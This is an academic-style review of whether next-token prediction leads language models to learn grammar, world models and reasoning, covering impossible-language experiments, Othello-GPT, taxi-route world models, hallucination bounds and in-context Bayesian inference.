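Linguists care about training models on only as much language as a child hears because they disagree about what children are born with. The speech a child hears is consistent with an unlimited number of grammars, yet children reliably arrive at the same complex rules. Noam Chomsky concluded that people are born with constraints on the grammars they can acquire, which he called Universal Grammar. His reasoning is known as the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

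Yes/no questions are a standard example. The question form of "Mary who doesn't like her car does like her bike" is "Does Mary who doesn't like her car like her bike?" The speaker moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. A rule that moved the first auxiliary in the sentence would be simpler to state, but it would produce "Doesn't Mary who like her car does like her bike?" Both rules give the same result on short sentences, and the longer sentences that distinguish them are rare in speech to children.

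Models trained on small amounts of text do badly on such cases. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) built a minimal-pair test of question formation and three other phenomena used in the argument. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 scored 65% on this test after training on 10 million words of partly child-directed text and 69% after 50 million, and was hardly better than chance on questions. In another experiment they cite, a Transformer trained on transcripts of conversations with children followed the main-clause rule in only 26% of test cases. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues also gave models three human-like biases, two of them specific to language. The biases improved the models' grammar in general but did not consistently help with the disputed phenomena.

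### Impossible languages

Chomsky has another objection, which would apply even to a model with perfect English. Human languages seem to share certain properties. For example, their rules refer to phrases and clauses, and no known language forms a negative by inserting a word at a fixed position, such as third in the sentence. A theory of human language should explain why people learn languages with these properties and not languages without them. Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in the *New York Times* in 2023 that programs like ChatGPT learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". If so, their success with English does not help explain why human languages have the properties they share.

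In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested the claim by training small GPT-2 networks from scratch on English and on altered versions of the same text. They trained five networks for each version. Each altered language had an English-like control, and the networks always learned the control best, though the size of the gap varied greatly.

| Change to the English text | Can the rule be undone? | Result compared with the control |
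|---|---|---|
| Shuffle every sentence at random | No | Highest loss |
| Shuffle in a fixed order for each sentence length | Yes | Next highest |
| Shuffle within windows of 3, 5 or 10 tokens | Yes | Smaller gap, smallest for 3 tokens |
| Reverse all or part of each sentence | Yes | Small gap |
| Move the verb's number marker four tokens or words later | Yes | Very small gap |

Random shuffling is poor evidence about the network because it makes the text less predictable. A sentence of ten different tokens has about 3.6 million possible orders, so choosing one at random adds up to 22 bits of entropy. The other changes add no entropy if their rules can be undone, because each altered sentence then corresponds to exactly one English sentence. A perfect predictor would have the same total loss on the altered text as on the original, so any remaining gap must come from the network and its training.

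The cases with moved verb markers matter most to the dispute, since linguists often cite counting rules as impossible in human languages. Kallini and colleagues therefore measured how well the networks predicted the marker itself. The networks did best when it came right after the verb, as in the control, but they also learned to predict it four tokens or four words later. The researchers then copied internal activity from a sentence with a plural subject into the same network while it processed a sentence with a singular subject, to see where this changed the predicted marker. In all three versions, the relevant information was at the subject in the early layers and moved to the last word before the marker in later ones. This is direct evidence that a network trained only on prediction can track a subject's number internally. But it also shows that such a network uses much the same mechanism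 for a natural rule and an unnatural one.

Kallini and colleagues suggest that the preference for English comes from information locality, the tendency of words that help predict each other to be close together. They attribute a preference for such text to next-token training itself.

### Replications and objections

Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, repeated the English shuffling experiments with a tenth of the text and got the same ranking. Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, accept the results but dispute the interpretation. They point out that the networks learned several of the impossible languages almost as easily as English. They argue that the fixed shuffles were hard because each sentence length had its own word order, so the network had to learn many arbitrary languages at once. Any learner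 would find that harder than learning one language, so they conclude that the difficulty doesn't indicate a human-like bias.

*Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) extended the method to nine languages and six alterations. GPT-2 had a lower average loss on the real language in only 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what coin flips would give (p = 0.89). It did better on the real language in 8 of the 9 languages when the alteration swapped neighbouring tokens, but in only 2 when whole sentences were reversed and only 2 when the first and third tokens were swapped.

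This is a serious challenge to any general claim that GPT-2 learns possible languages more easily than impossible ones, but it has weaknesses. Counting only the direction of each difference gives a tiny difference the same weight as a large one, and many of the curves nearly coincided. The total computing time they report matches a single run per dataset, while Kallini and colleagues ran five. They also split text into tokens differently and changed some training settings. They concede that these choices could have changed the results, but argue that a measure of human-like bias shouldn't be so sensitive to them.

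*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a third experiment, in which GPT-2 reached a loss of 0.83 on English and 1.81 on reversed English, a far larger gap than the earlier studies would suggest. The experiment used only one network per condition, so it adds little evidence.

Ziv and colleagues also cite the linguist Tim Hunter, who objects that Kallini and colleagues never compared impossible languages with ones based on constituents, the phrases that make up a sentence. In the control with verb markers, for example, the marker goes directly after the verb, which is also a rule about position, with a distance of zero. A preference for this rule over one with a distance of four could be a preference for short distances, unrelated to phrases.

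Together, these experiments contradict the claim that language models learn every language equally well. They don't show that the models share the human bias Chomsky has in mind, because the clearest gaps come from scrambling word order and the gaps for counting rules are small.

### Learning grammar and learning it as children do

Some researchers draw much stronger conclusions in favour of the models. Steven Piantadosi argues in a 2024 paper that language models refute Chomsky's approach to language. If a network can acquire a language without built-in grammar, the argument goes, then people could too. Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, who both worked on Kallini and colleagues' experiments, wrote in 2025 that Transformers and related models "have inductive biases that align with human language".

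In *The Darwinian mind of the machine* (2026), the linguists Marc van Oostendorp and Roberta D'Alessandro reply from within generative grammar, Chomsky's tradition. They hold that a child's language matures as experience triggers a faculty that is already there. Training a language model, they argue, resembles the evolution of such a faculty, because the network starts out random and is shaped by text that would take a person thousands of years to read. The network may even acquire something like Universal Grammar, but its success would not be evidence about whether children are born with a Universal Grammar. They add that the network is not a blank slate even before training, because its architecture restricts what it can learn.

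The comparison with evolution is loose, since gradient descent does not rely on random variation. It also fits poorly with networks trained on 100 million words, an amount a person could hear or read. Even without the comparison, Piantadosi's argument has a gap, because showing that children could do without inborn grammar would require a model that reaches human competence from roughly the input a child gets. The small models have not reached it, and bigger models use far more text. Bazin and colleagues conclude that evidence from language models has neither refuted the argument from the poverty of the stimulus nor shown that Universal Grammar is necessary.

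The evidence that prediction produces grammatical competence is much stronger. The LSTMs of 2018 and the small GPT-2 networks learned a good deal of grammar from prediction alone. When Piper's GPT-2 generated a false history of the 1880 presidency, its phrasing was still grammatical. Being able to learn counting rules would not hurt such a system, because human text would never require them. In *Bigger is not always better*, Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025) conclude from the first BabyLM challenge that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized amount of text, but not yet in a way that plausibly explains how humans learn.

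Some evidence also suggests that children and language models respond to different things. GPT-2 networks trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children scored 61% on the BLiMP grammar test, the same as networks trained on 4.3 million words of Wikipedia. But child-oriented text did help on a test by Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, so the effect depends on the test.

Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro propose two more informative tests. The first is to teach a trained model a new language and see whether it learns a real one quickly but struggles with an impossible one. Kallini and colleagues and Ziv and colleagues did not test this, because they trained all their networks from scratch. The second is to check whether a model's judgments match native speakers' clear intuitions about constructions so rare that they almost certainly never occur in the training text. A network that had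 learned only common patterns would have little basis for matching those intuitions.

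## Does predicting text require knowledge of the world it describes?

Grammar only partly constrains the next word. After "In 1880 the president of the United States was", grammar allows almost any name, and a network needs information about who was president to put most of its probability on "Rutherford". A network could get many such facts right by storing a great many phrases, or by representing the places, events and processes they describe. Researchers disagree about how far prediction training takes networks beyond storing phrases.

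### The hidden causes of text

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well means that you "understand the underlying reality that led to ...". He argued that because the statistics of text result from what happens in the world and what people think and feel, compressing those statistics requires working out what produces them.

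The argument can be put mathematically. Let z stand for a hidden cause, meaning whatever produced the text without being written in it. The best possible prediction is then

p(next | text) = Σ p(next | text, z) · p(z | text), summed over every possible z

The right factor is the probability of each hidden cause, given the text so far. The left factor is what a writer would put next if that cause were the real one. A predictor that matches this sum everywhere gives the same probabilities as someone who infers the causes of a text and then works out what would follow from them.

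*AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) illustrates this with a line from a geometry proof with one symbol missing. A reader who recognises the style can guess that the symbol names a point, while one who knows some geometry and has read the previous page can be nearly certain which point it is.

Predicting a text can require knowledge that its writer didn't have. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* takes an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which doctors record case histories of a new disease that they don't understand. A doctor can write "spikes a fever" just by looking at a thermometer, but predicting those words from the earlier notes is harder. A weak predictor might rely on "cough" and "fever" often appearing together, but a more accurate one would have to capture something about how the disease develops.

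Like other arguments from a perfect predictor, this one doesn't explain how a real network arrives at its probabilities. *I Predict Therefore I Am* partly answers that question for text generated from hidden discrete concepts. It proves that, under certain conditions, next-token training gives a network internal representations that approximate the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities given the text. The proof covers cases in which different concepts can produce the same text. In *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, Zhang et al. used probes, which are small models trained to read information from a network's internal activity, and found that large language models encode the mixture of topics in a document. But a topic is a very coarse hidden cause, and a network can represent that an article is about shipping without representing where any ship is.

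### The octopus test

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that meaning cannot be learned from text alone. They define meaning as the relation between linguistic forms and the intentions people use them to communicate, which usually concern things outside language. In their thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns the patterns in the messages well enough to cut the cable and reply in place of one speaker.

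The octopus handles small talk well, but then the remaining speaker sends instructions for building a coconut catapult. As *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) retells the story, the octopus can't understand the instructions because it has no experience of coconuts or catapults. Later, a bear attacks the speaker, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus has no useful advice.

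The octopus fails partly because it has read so little. Web text contains many descriptions of bears, sticks and catapults, and language models now answer such questions easily. But Bender and Koller hold that form alone, however much of it there is, does not supply the connection to things outside language.

Whether that counts against language models depends partly on how "meaning" is defined. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes a word's reference, the thing it picks out, from what the philosopher Gottlob Frege called its sense, roughly the way it presents that thing. A system trained only on text has no access to the things words refer to, but the paper argues that its representations could still carry something like sense.

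Text also contains more information about meaning than one might expect. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) cites a finding by Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) that language models learn something about entailment, where the truth of one sentence guarantees the truth of another, from co-occurrence alone. They based their test on the theory that people avoid redundancy, so a writer who has said "I have two cats" will seldom add "I have a cat". The probabilities could be used to detect entailment well above chance, but entailed sentences were more likely to follow, not less, because people repeat themselves more than the theory predicts.

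*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* offers another reply to the octopus argument. Researchers have mapped language models' internal representations of words onto vision models' representations, accurately enough to retrieve visual concepts from text representations. This suggests that the two kinds of training capture some of the same structure. But the result only partly answers the argument, because someone still has to supply or discover the mapping between words and images.

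### Where the two arguments part

Sutskever addresses how much information text carries, while Bender and Koller address what connects a word to a thing. Their arguments conflict only over whether someone could recover the state of the world from text alone. If people in two possible worlds would write the same texts with the same probabilities, no predictor could use text to distinguish the worlds, and representing the right one would not lower its loss. But if the two worlds would produce even slightly different text, a perfect predictor's probabilities must reflect the difference.

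A complete mirror image of our world is an example of the first situation. Its inhabitants would use "left" for the side we call "right" and write the same books. A predictor could learn from those books that left is opposite to right and that most people write with their right hand, but not which side the word "left" refers to. In contrast, text does carry information about where Paris is relative to London, because moving Paris would change much of what people write.

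Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, measure how much an utterance leaves open. Let M be the meaning that a speaker intends, U the words, and C the context that speaker and listener share. The uncertainty about the meaning that remains after reading the words is

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

H(M | U, C) is the ambiguity that remains even for a listener who knows the context, and I(M; C | U) is the ambiguity that the context would remove. In an example borrowed from Ludwig Wittgenstein, a builder shouts "Slab!", meaning that a co-worker should bring one.

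From this, Cheng and Cotterell derive a ceiling on how often any system can recover the intended meaning from the words. If there are eight possible meanings and the words leave two bits of uncertainty on average, no system can be right more than about 63% of the time. More training text cannot raise that ceiling. A person reading the same words without the context faces it too, so it is a limit on what the text can convey. Cheng and Cotterell also count earlier conversation as context, which a language model can read when it is written down. The ceiling therefore matters most for circumstances that nobody wrote down. It also applies only to what a particular speaker meant, which is a narrower question than whether a corpus shows how the world works.

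### When text is sufficient

Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer*, states that a predictor can do without the unwritten circumstances only when the text is a sufficient statistic for them. This means that once you know the text, learning the circumstances would not change your prediction of the next token. Formally, I(next; Z | text) must be zero or close to it, where Z is the circumstances.

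In Corielli's example, one source alternates between zeros and ones, and the other produces them by tossing a fair coin. The paper allows switches between sources, but to simplify the arithmetic, assume that one source, chosen with equal probability, produces the whole text. If the text so far is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, the first symbol doesn't help distinguish the sources, but a coin would produce the next five alternations only once in 32 tries. An ideal predictor therefore assigns a probability of 32/33, or 97%, to the alternating source, and a probability of 98.5% to 0 as the next symbol.

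| Actual source | Its probability given the text | Average loss without knowing the source (bits) | Average loss knowing the source (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 97% | 0.02 | 0 |
| Coin | 3% | 3.03 | 1 |
| Weighted average | | 0.11 | 0.03 |

The predictor is perfectly calibrated over all texts that begin this way, and knowing the source would lower its average loss by only 0.08 bits. But whenever the source is the coin, the predictor is almost certain about a random outcome. Text can be nearly sufficient on average and still be badly misleading in particular cases, because those cases barely affect the average loss.

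Corielli then adds an outside signal about the source, such as a retrieved document or the output of a tool. A signal that points to the coin changes the predictor's favoured explanation only if its reliability exceeds the probability the predictor already gives to the alternating source, here 97%. A signal that is right 90% of the time would lower that probability to 78%. The predictor must also have learned to treat the signal as evidence.

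Experiments on what real networks learn about hidden states often use small artificial worlds, because researchers then know exactly what the hidden state is.

### Othello-GPT

Othello is a board game in which a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained an eight-layer Transformer, called Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in lists of moves. The network had 60 tokens, one for each square that can receive a disc during play. It received neither the rules nor a picture of the board. The main training set had 20 million games of random legal moves, so the training was pure prediction, but not of human text.

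After training, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorising games could not explain this. When the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, and retrained the network, its predictions were illegal 0.02% of the time on the games it had never seen.

Li and colleagues then used probes to read from the network's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums, were wrong on more than 20% of squares. Slightly more complex probes were wrong on 1.7%. The same probes were wrong about a quarter of the time on a network with random weights, so most of the information came from training.

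A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers edited the representation. Partway through a forward pass, they adjusted the network's internal activity until the probe's output showed one disc in the other colour, then let the network finish its prediction. If the network used the board representation, it should now predict moves that are legal on the edited board. For boards that could arise in a real game, its predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game could reach. This is strong evidence that Othello-GPT computed its moves from an internal board.

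Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg (2023) later found that linear probes did work if the labels were "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". The network predicts moves for both players in turn, so representing each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent lets it use the same rules for both.

Othello is a favourable case. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) points out that the moves completely encode the hidden state, since anyone who knows the rules can work out the board from them. In Corielli's terms, the text is exactly sufficient. Each move also depends directly on the board, so tracking it lowers the loss at nearly every token. Ordinary text, by contrast, describes most of its circumstances only partly.

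### Places and dates in language models

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for world knowledge in models trained on ordinary text. They fed the names of places, historical figures and artworks, as well as news headlines, to Pythia base models and to the base versions of Meta's Llama 2, which have up to 70 billion weights. They recorded the internal activity at the last token of each input and trained linear probes to predict from it the latitude and longitude of the place, or the date of the person, work or event.

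For names the probe had not been trained on, the largest model's activity explained about 91% of the variation in coordinates for places around the world, 86% for places in the United States, and 46% for places in New York City. It also explained about 84% of the variation in the death dates of historical figures. The New York result may be lower because less text describes where individual buildings stand. Pythia did worse than Llama 2 models of similar size, which had trained on several times as much text.

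The probe might have learned the geography itself, for instance that names associated with France go in one part of the map. To check, Gurnee and Tegmark left entire countries or regions out of the probe's training data. The probe placed locations in those regions much less accurately, though still better than chance. It tended to get their direction from other places right but their exact position wrong. Gurnee and Tegmark interpreted this as weak evidence that the models contain a spatial layout and that the probe has to learn how to convert it to latitude and longitude.

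Learning such a layout may not require much understanding. Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan reported in *Language Encodes Geographical Information* (2009) that the relative positions of American cities could be estimated from simple word statistics in newspapers, because writers tend to mention nearby cities in similar contexts. Location leaves clear traces in text, so a network can learn it easily. This is consistent with the claim that prediction leads to geographical knowledge. But a set of coordinates is less than a world model, an internal representation of how things are and how they change. The probe results don't show that a model could use the layout to plan a journey or work out which places lie between two others.

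*Grounding Without Corrective Control* predicts that text-only models will be reliable where a large amount of stable text accurately reflects the facts, and fragile on facts that are recent, obscure, or known only through perception or measurement. The difference between major cities and New York buildings fits this pattern.

### Accurate routes and an incoherent map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues used taxi journeys in Manhattan, where a real map was available for comparison. They turned the journeys into lists of turns and trained Transformers to predict the next turn, given a starting point and a destination. They trained some networks on shortest routes, others on shortest routes with some noise, and others on random routes.

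The networks did extremely well on the usual measures. Their top prediction was a legal turn nearly 100% of the time, and a probe could identify the current intersection from the shortest-route network's activity with 91% accuracy. Vafa and colleagues then tested two properties that any coherent map must have. The network should accept the same continuations after any two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination, and the continuations it accepts should differ when the routes reach different intersections.

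The shortest-route network passed the same-intersection test only about 10% of the time, and the random-route network passed about half the time. When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by a network's routes, it contained streets that don't exist, some of which ran in physically impossible directions or passed over other streets. In one condition, forcing a detour on about 1% of turns reduced the share of valid routes from nearly 100% to about two-thirds.

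The network trained on random routes handled detours much better and almost always distinguished different intersections. The training objective was the same, but random routes include many more ways of reaching and leaving each intersection. Vafa and colleagues also found that an Othello network trained on random games passed their tests, while one trained on championship games did not. Skilled players choose only a small share of legal moves, so their games give less evidence about the rules. Human text is more like championship games in this respect, since people mostly write about what usually happens or what interests them.

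In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), the same research group tested whether a network trained on prediction learns physical law. They trained a Transformer with 109 million weights to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated sequences, which it did very accurately. They then trained it briefly on a small number of examples to output the force on each planet. A network that had represented the planets' motion in Newton's terms should have needed only a few examples, because gravity depends simply on mass and distance. But its force predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula to describe them, they got a complicated one that did not resemble Newton's law and changed with the sample of solar systems.

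This doesn't rule out that some predictor could learn Newtonian mechanics. A planet's orbit has a regular shape, so a network can predict future positions from past ones without calculating any force. The training data also contained no forces. Newton's law would have been useful mainly for questions outside the training data, and prediction loss doesn't reward a network for being able to answer those.

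### World models and collections of heuristics

Vafa and colleagues' results show why accurate prediction is weak evidence for a world model. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar et al., 2025) compares the problem to Ptolemy's astronomy. Ptolemy's Earth-centred model could predict where the Moon would appear in the sky, but it wrongly implied that the Moon was sometimes twice as close to Earth as at other times. The observations it was built to fit did not include the Moon's distance.

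A collection of heuristics can predict text or taxi routes. For routes, one rule might cover journeys down Broadway and another journeys across town, without any shared representation of the intersection where they meet. A world model would represent that intersection once, update the taxi's position after each turn, and use the same rule for what comes next however the taxi got there. On common routes, both systems make the same predictions and have the same loss. They differ after a rare combination of turns, or when someone edits the internal state or asks a new question about it.

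A perfect next-token predictor would pass the taxi tests regardless of how it worked internally. Its next-token probabilities at each step determine the probability of every longer continuation, so two routes to the same state would get the same continuations. The networks failed because their errors were concentrated in situations that were rare in the training and test routes, where even large errors add almost nothing to average loss.

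World models and heuristics are also not entirely distinct. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 analysis, found signs that Othello-GPT worked out the board using many local rules, each covering a particular pattern of moves and occupied squares. Together, those rules produced a board accurate enough for researchers to read and edit. How far a network has a world model therefore depends partly on how many situations its rules cover and whether they agree with one another.

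### Changing the training objective

If next-token prediction alone does too little to make a network form a coherent state, developers could add another training objective. Teoh and colleagues explain that a Transformer can access any earlier token at any step, so it doesn't have to gather everything relevant into one summary at each step. They call such a summary a belief state if it contains everything needed to predict the rest of the text. Their method, NextLat, trains the network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. They prove that a network that does both perfectly must have belief states, which perfect next-token prediction alone doesn't guarantee. They also report more compact representations and better planning than with ordinary training. Because NextLat adds an objective to next-token prediction, these gains show what the usual objective leaves out.

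Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, tried predicting several future tokens at once. They trained small Transformers to find routes through artificial street networks with 100 intersections, then compared the networks' internal states on different journeys at the same position with the same destination. A similarity of 1 would mean the states pointed in exactly the same direction. Next-token training gave 0.22, predicting four tokens gave 0.32, and predicting four tokens while also tying the predictions to the network's actual later states gave 0.38. The networks found correct routes about 97% of the time, so low similarity did not prevent good performance.

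Training a model to predict further ahead can make it less accurate about which moves are possible. In a tiny example, the only routes in the training data were A to C to E and B to D to E. A model trained to predict two steps ahead began to favour a move from A to D, which never occurred in the data, because D also leads to E. The researchers added the extra constraint on internal states to prevent such shortcuts.

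Predicting the record can even conflict with modelling what produced it. In *CausalNTP*, Arpit (2026) built an artificial world in which each quantity depends on certain others, but the recorded value sometimes has its sign flipped (10% of the time, for example). Quantities further along the causal chain depend on the flipped value, so when one of them appears earlier in the text, it reveals whether a flip has happened. A predictor that uses this clue has a lower training loss but does worse at estimating the unflipped value, which depends only on the true causes. The predictor's inference is correct for its task, since the recorded value is what comes next, though Arpit calls this a failure of next-token prediction. Similarly, when a human text shows signs that its writer misread a thermometer, the best prediction is the wrong temperature that the writer would have recorded.

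*Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) proves a theorem about networks that run their internal state forward without writing any tokens. A network can predict every next token perfectly and still have components in its internal state that don't affect its output. If those components drift randomly, the error in the simulated state grows in proportion to the number of steps. This error cannot show up in next-token loss on real text. Whether networks can infer hidden states step by step is closely related to whether prediction produces reasoning.

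### Why a calibrated predictor states false facts

Even a network with an excellent world model would sometimes state falsehoods, because some facts don't follow from anything else. For example, a reader who has never come across a person's birthday can't work it out from knowledge of history or biology.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often this must happen. Suppose a corpus contains 100,000 statements of someone's birthday, and 20,000 of them are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that it was the only one about that person, in which case a network trained on the rest has no information about the date. So the next statement from the same source also has about a 20% chance of being about someone whose birthday isn't in the corpus. This is the Good–Turing estimate,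 which the statistician I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's.

For a new person, the best prediction gives each of the 365 days about the same probability, so a date sampled from it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. The network will therefore state a false birthday in about 20% of all cases, even if it has memorised every date in its training text. It would make more errors if it failed to store some of the dates it saw only once. Kalai and colleagues prove a general version for arbitrary facts of this kind. The error rate is at least the share of facts seen exactly once, minus small corrections for sample size, the number of possible wrong answers, and any miscalibration.

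Kalai and colleagues extend their argument to other sorts of error by relating generating answers to classifying them. Any language model can be used to classify answers as valid or invalid, by accepting those whose probability exceeds some threshold. If valid and invalid answers are hard to tell apart, this classifier will make mistakes, and the model must have given invalid answers a corresponding share of its probability. The model's rate of false output is at least about twice the classifier's error rate on an even mixture of valid and invalid answers, again minus corrections. A model can therefore produce falsehoods either because the facts have no pattern or because it is too weak to learn the pattern they have.

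Kalai and Vempala (2024) used the same reasoning about unseen facts in an earlier proof. *Innovation* (2026) describes the proof's main quantities as the missing mass (the probability of statements absent from the training corpus) and the share of a model's output that is false. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) concludes from the proof that better calibration alone cannot eliminate false statements.

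The network could avoid stating falsehoods by declining to answer, but prediction training discourages this. Suppose writers who begin a sentence with "She was born on" give a date 99% of the time and say the date is unknown 1% of the time. A network that raised the probability of "an unknown date" to 50% would state fewer falsehoods, but its average loss at that point would rise by 0.92 bits. Human writers seldom start such a sentence unless they know how it ends, but a predictor has to continue it whether or not it has the information.

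Post-training could teach a model to abstain, since it can reward something other than matching human text. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't, because most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues' analysis identifies two contributors, the missing fact and the reward for guessing, but doesn't separate them experimentally.

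A base model's probabilities may still show that the date is a guess. They are spread almost evenly over 365 days, whereas for a famous person they are concentrated on one. Sampling picks a single date in both cases, and the resulting sentences look equally confident.

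## Does predicting text produce reasoning?

Sutskever's best-known example of what prediction requires is a detective novel in which the detective finally names the culprit. A predictor that has worked through the clues can give the right name a high probability. Reasoning here means combining information to reach a conclusion that the text hasn't stated, and in this case it clearly lowers the loss. But with ten equally likely suspects, solving the case lowers the total loss by only 3.3 bits in a book of perhaps 100,000 tokens, or about 0.00003 bits per token. Training on prediction much more strongly rewards inferences that help on every page, and one of the most useful is working out what sort of passage the text belongs to.

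### In-context learning as inference

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) discuss a prompt that contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020, predicts "Polish" as the most likely continuation, although nobody trained it to learn from examples. They argue that documents usually follow one hidden pattern, such as short biographies giving a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A network that infers the pattern from the early sentences predicts the later ones better, and the same inference works on a prompt.

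A simple example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose a passage of sentences like "Albert Einstein was German" comes from either a list of nationalities or miscellaneous notes about famous people. A nationality follows "was" 90% of the time in the list and 30% of the time in the notes. Lists are rarer, so before any examples the probability that the passage is a list is 20%. Each nationality is three times as likely in a list as in the notes, so by Bayes' rule it triples the odds that the passage is a list.

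| Nationalities seen so far | Probability that the passage is a list | Probability that a nationality comes next | Cost if it does (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 42% | 1.25 |
| 1 | 43% | 56% | 0.84 |
| 2 | 69% | 72% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 87% | 82% | 0.28 |
| 4 | 95% | 87% | 0.20 |

The prediction in each row is the average of 90% and 30%, weighted by the probabilities of the two sources. This is the same sum over hidden causes as before, with the task as the hidden cause. The network's weights stay the same from the first row to the last, but its predictions improve as if it had learned the task.

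Prompts made of examples differ from ordinary text, because a biography would not normally go from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that a predictor can still infer the pattern the examples share. Each example favours the true pattern over a wrong one by some factor on average, so the weight of the wrong pattern shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. This works as long as the tokens inside an example carry more information about the pattern than the unnatural joins between examples destroy. Longer examples therefore help, even if the extra tokens are part of the question. The proof assumes a perfect predictor and training text from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and produce tokens that depend on the state.

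To test the theory on real networks, Xie and colleagues trained small Transformers and LSTMs to predict about 10 million tokens generated from five such patterns. Accuracy on prompts rose with the number and length of the examples. It did not rise when the training text came from a single pattern or contained random transitions, so seeing many combinations of tokens was not enough. Nor did it rise when the prompts followed patterns absent from training. In this setting, in-context learning selected among tasks the network had learned in training and did not add new ones.

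The same experiments show that prediction loss can be a poor guide to this ability. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a 12-layer Transformer had a loss of 1.33 on new text and answered 81% of prompts correctly. An LSTM had a slightly worse loss of 1.35 but answered 96% correctly. Xie and colleagues suggest that LSTMs may do well because they resemble the hidden Markov models that produced the data.

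### Do language models update as Bayes' rule requires?

Coin flips are a cleaner test on language models because the correct answer is known at every step. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) asked several base models to complete sentences such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". The models favoured heads, usually giving it a probability of 60% to 80%, and largely ignored statements such as "When I flip coins, they land on heads 20% of the time". But when the prompt contained a series of flips, their predictions moved towards the observed frequency. Three flips made a large difference, although some error remained even after 100.

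The researchers then changed the coin's bias halfway through, from 75% heads to 25%. The models' probabilities fitted Bayesian updating well if older flips counted for less. For example, if each flip loses a tenth of its weight with every new one, the prediction depends mostly on the last ten or so. Among the Pythia base models, the largest generally tracked the evidence less accurately than smaller ones.

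Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, reject the Bayesian account. They imagine a drug trial in which 50 of 100 patients have results, and a language model fills in the rest. The order of patients carries no information and invented results add no evidence, so the model's prediction for patient 100 should be the same on average whether it predicts that patient immediately or first invents results for patients 51 to 99. Any Bayesian learner that treats the order as irrelevant must have this property, called the martingale property. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated it in some settings. Their predictions stayed stable over short invented sequences but drifted over longer ones.

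This rules out exact Bayesian inference that treats the order of the data as irrelevant. But a system doing Bayesian inference could fail the same test if it expected the source to change, because it would give more weight to recent flips. That expectation is reasonable for human text, where order nearly always matters. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also been through post-training, so their failures cannot be attributed to prediction alone.

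### Belief states inside small networks

A network could produce roughly Bayesian predictions without representing probabilities over hidden causes. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked inside small Transformers to see whether they represent such probabilities. The residual stream is the list of numbers at each token that every layer reads and adds to.

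One example is a source that repeats 0, 1 and then a random digit. A reader who starts at an unknown point has to work out their position in the cycle. The belief state is the set of probabilities the reader assigns to the possible positions.

| Digits seen | Fixed 0 comes next | Fixed 1 comes next | Random digit comes next | Probability that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
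| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

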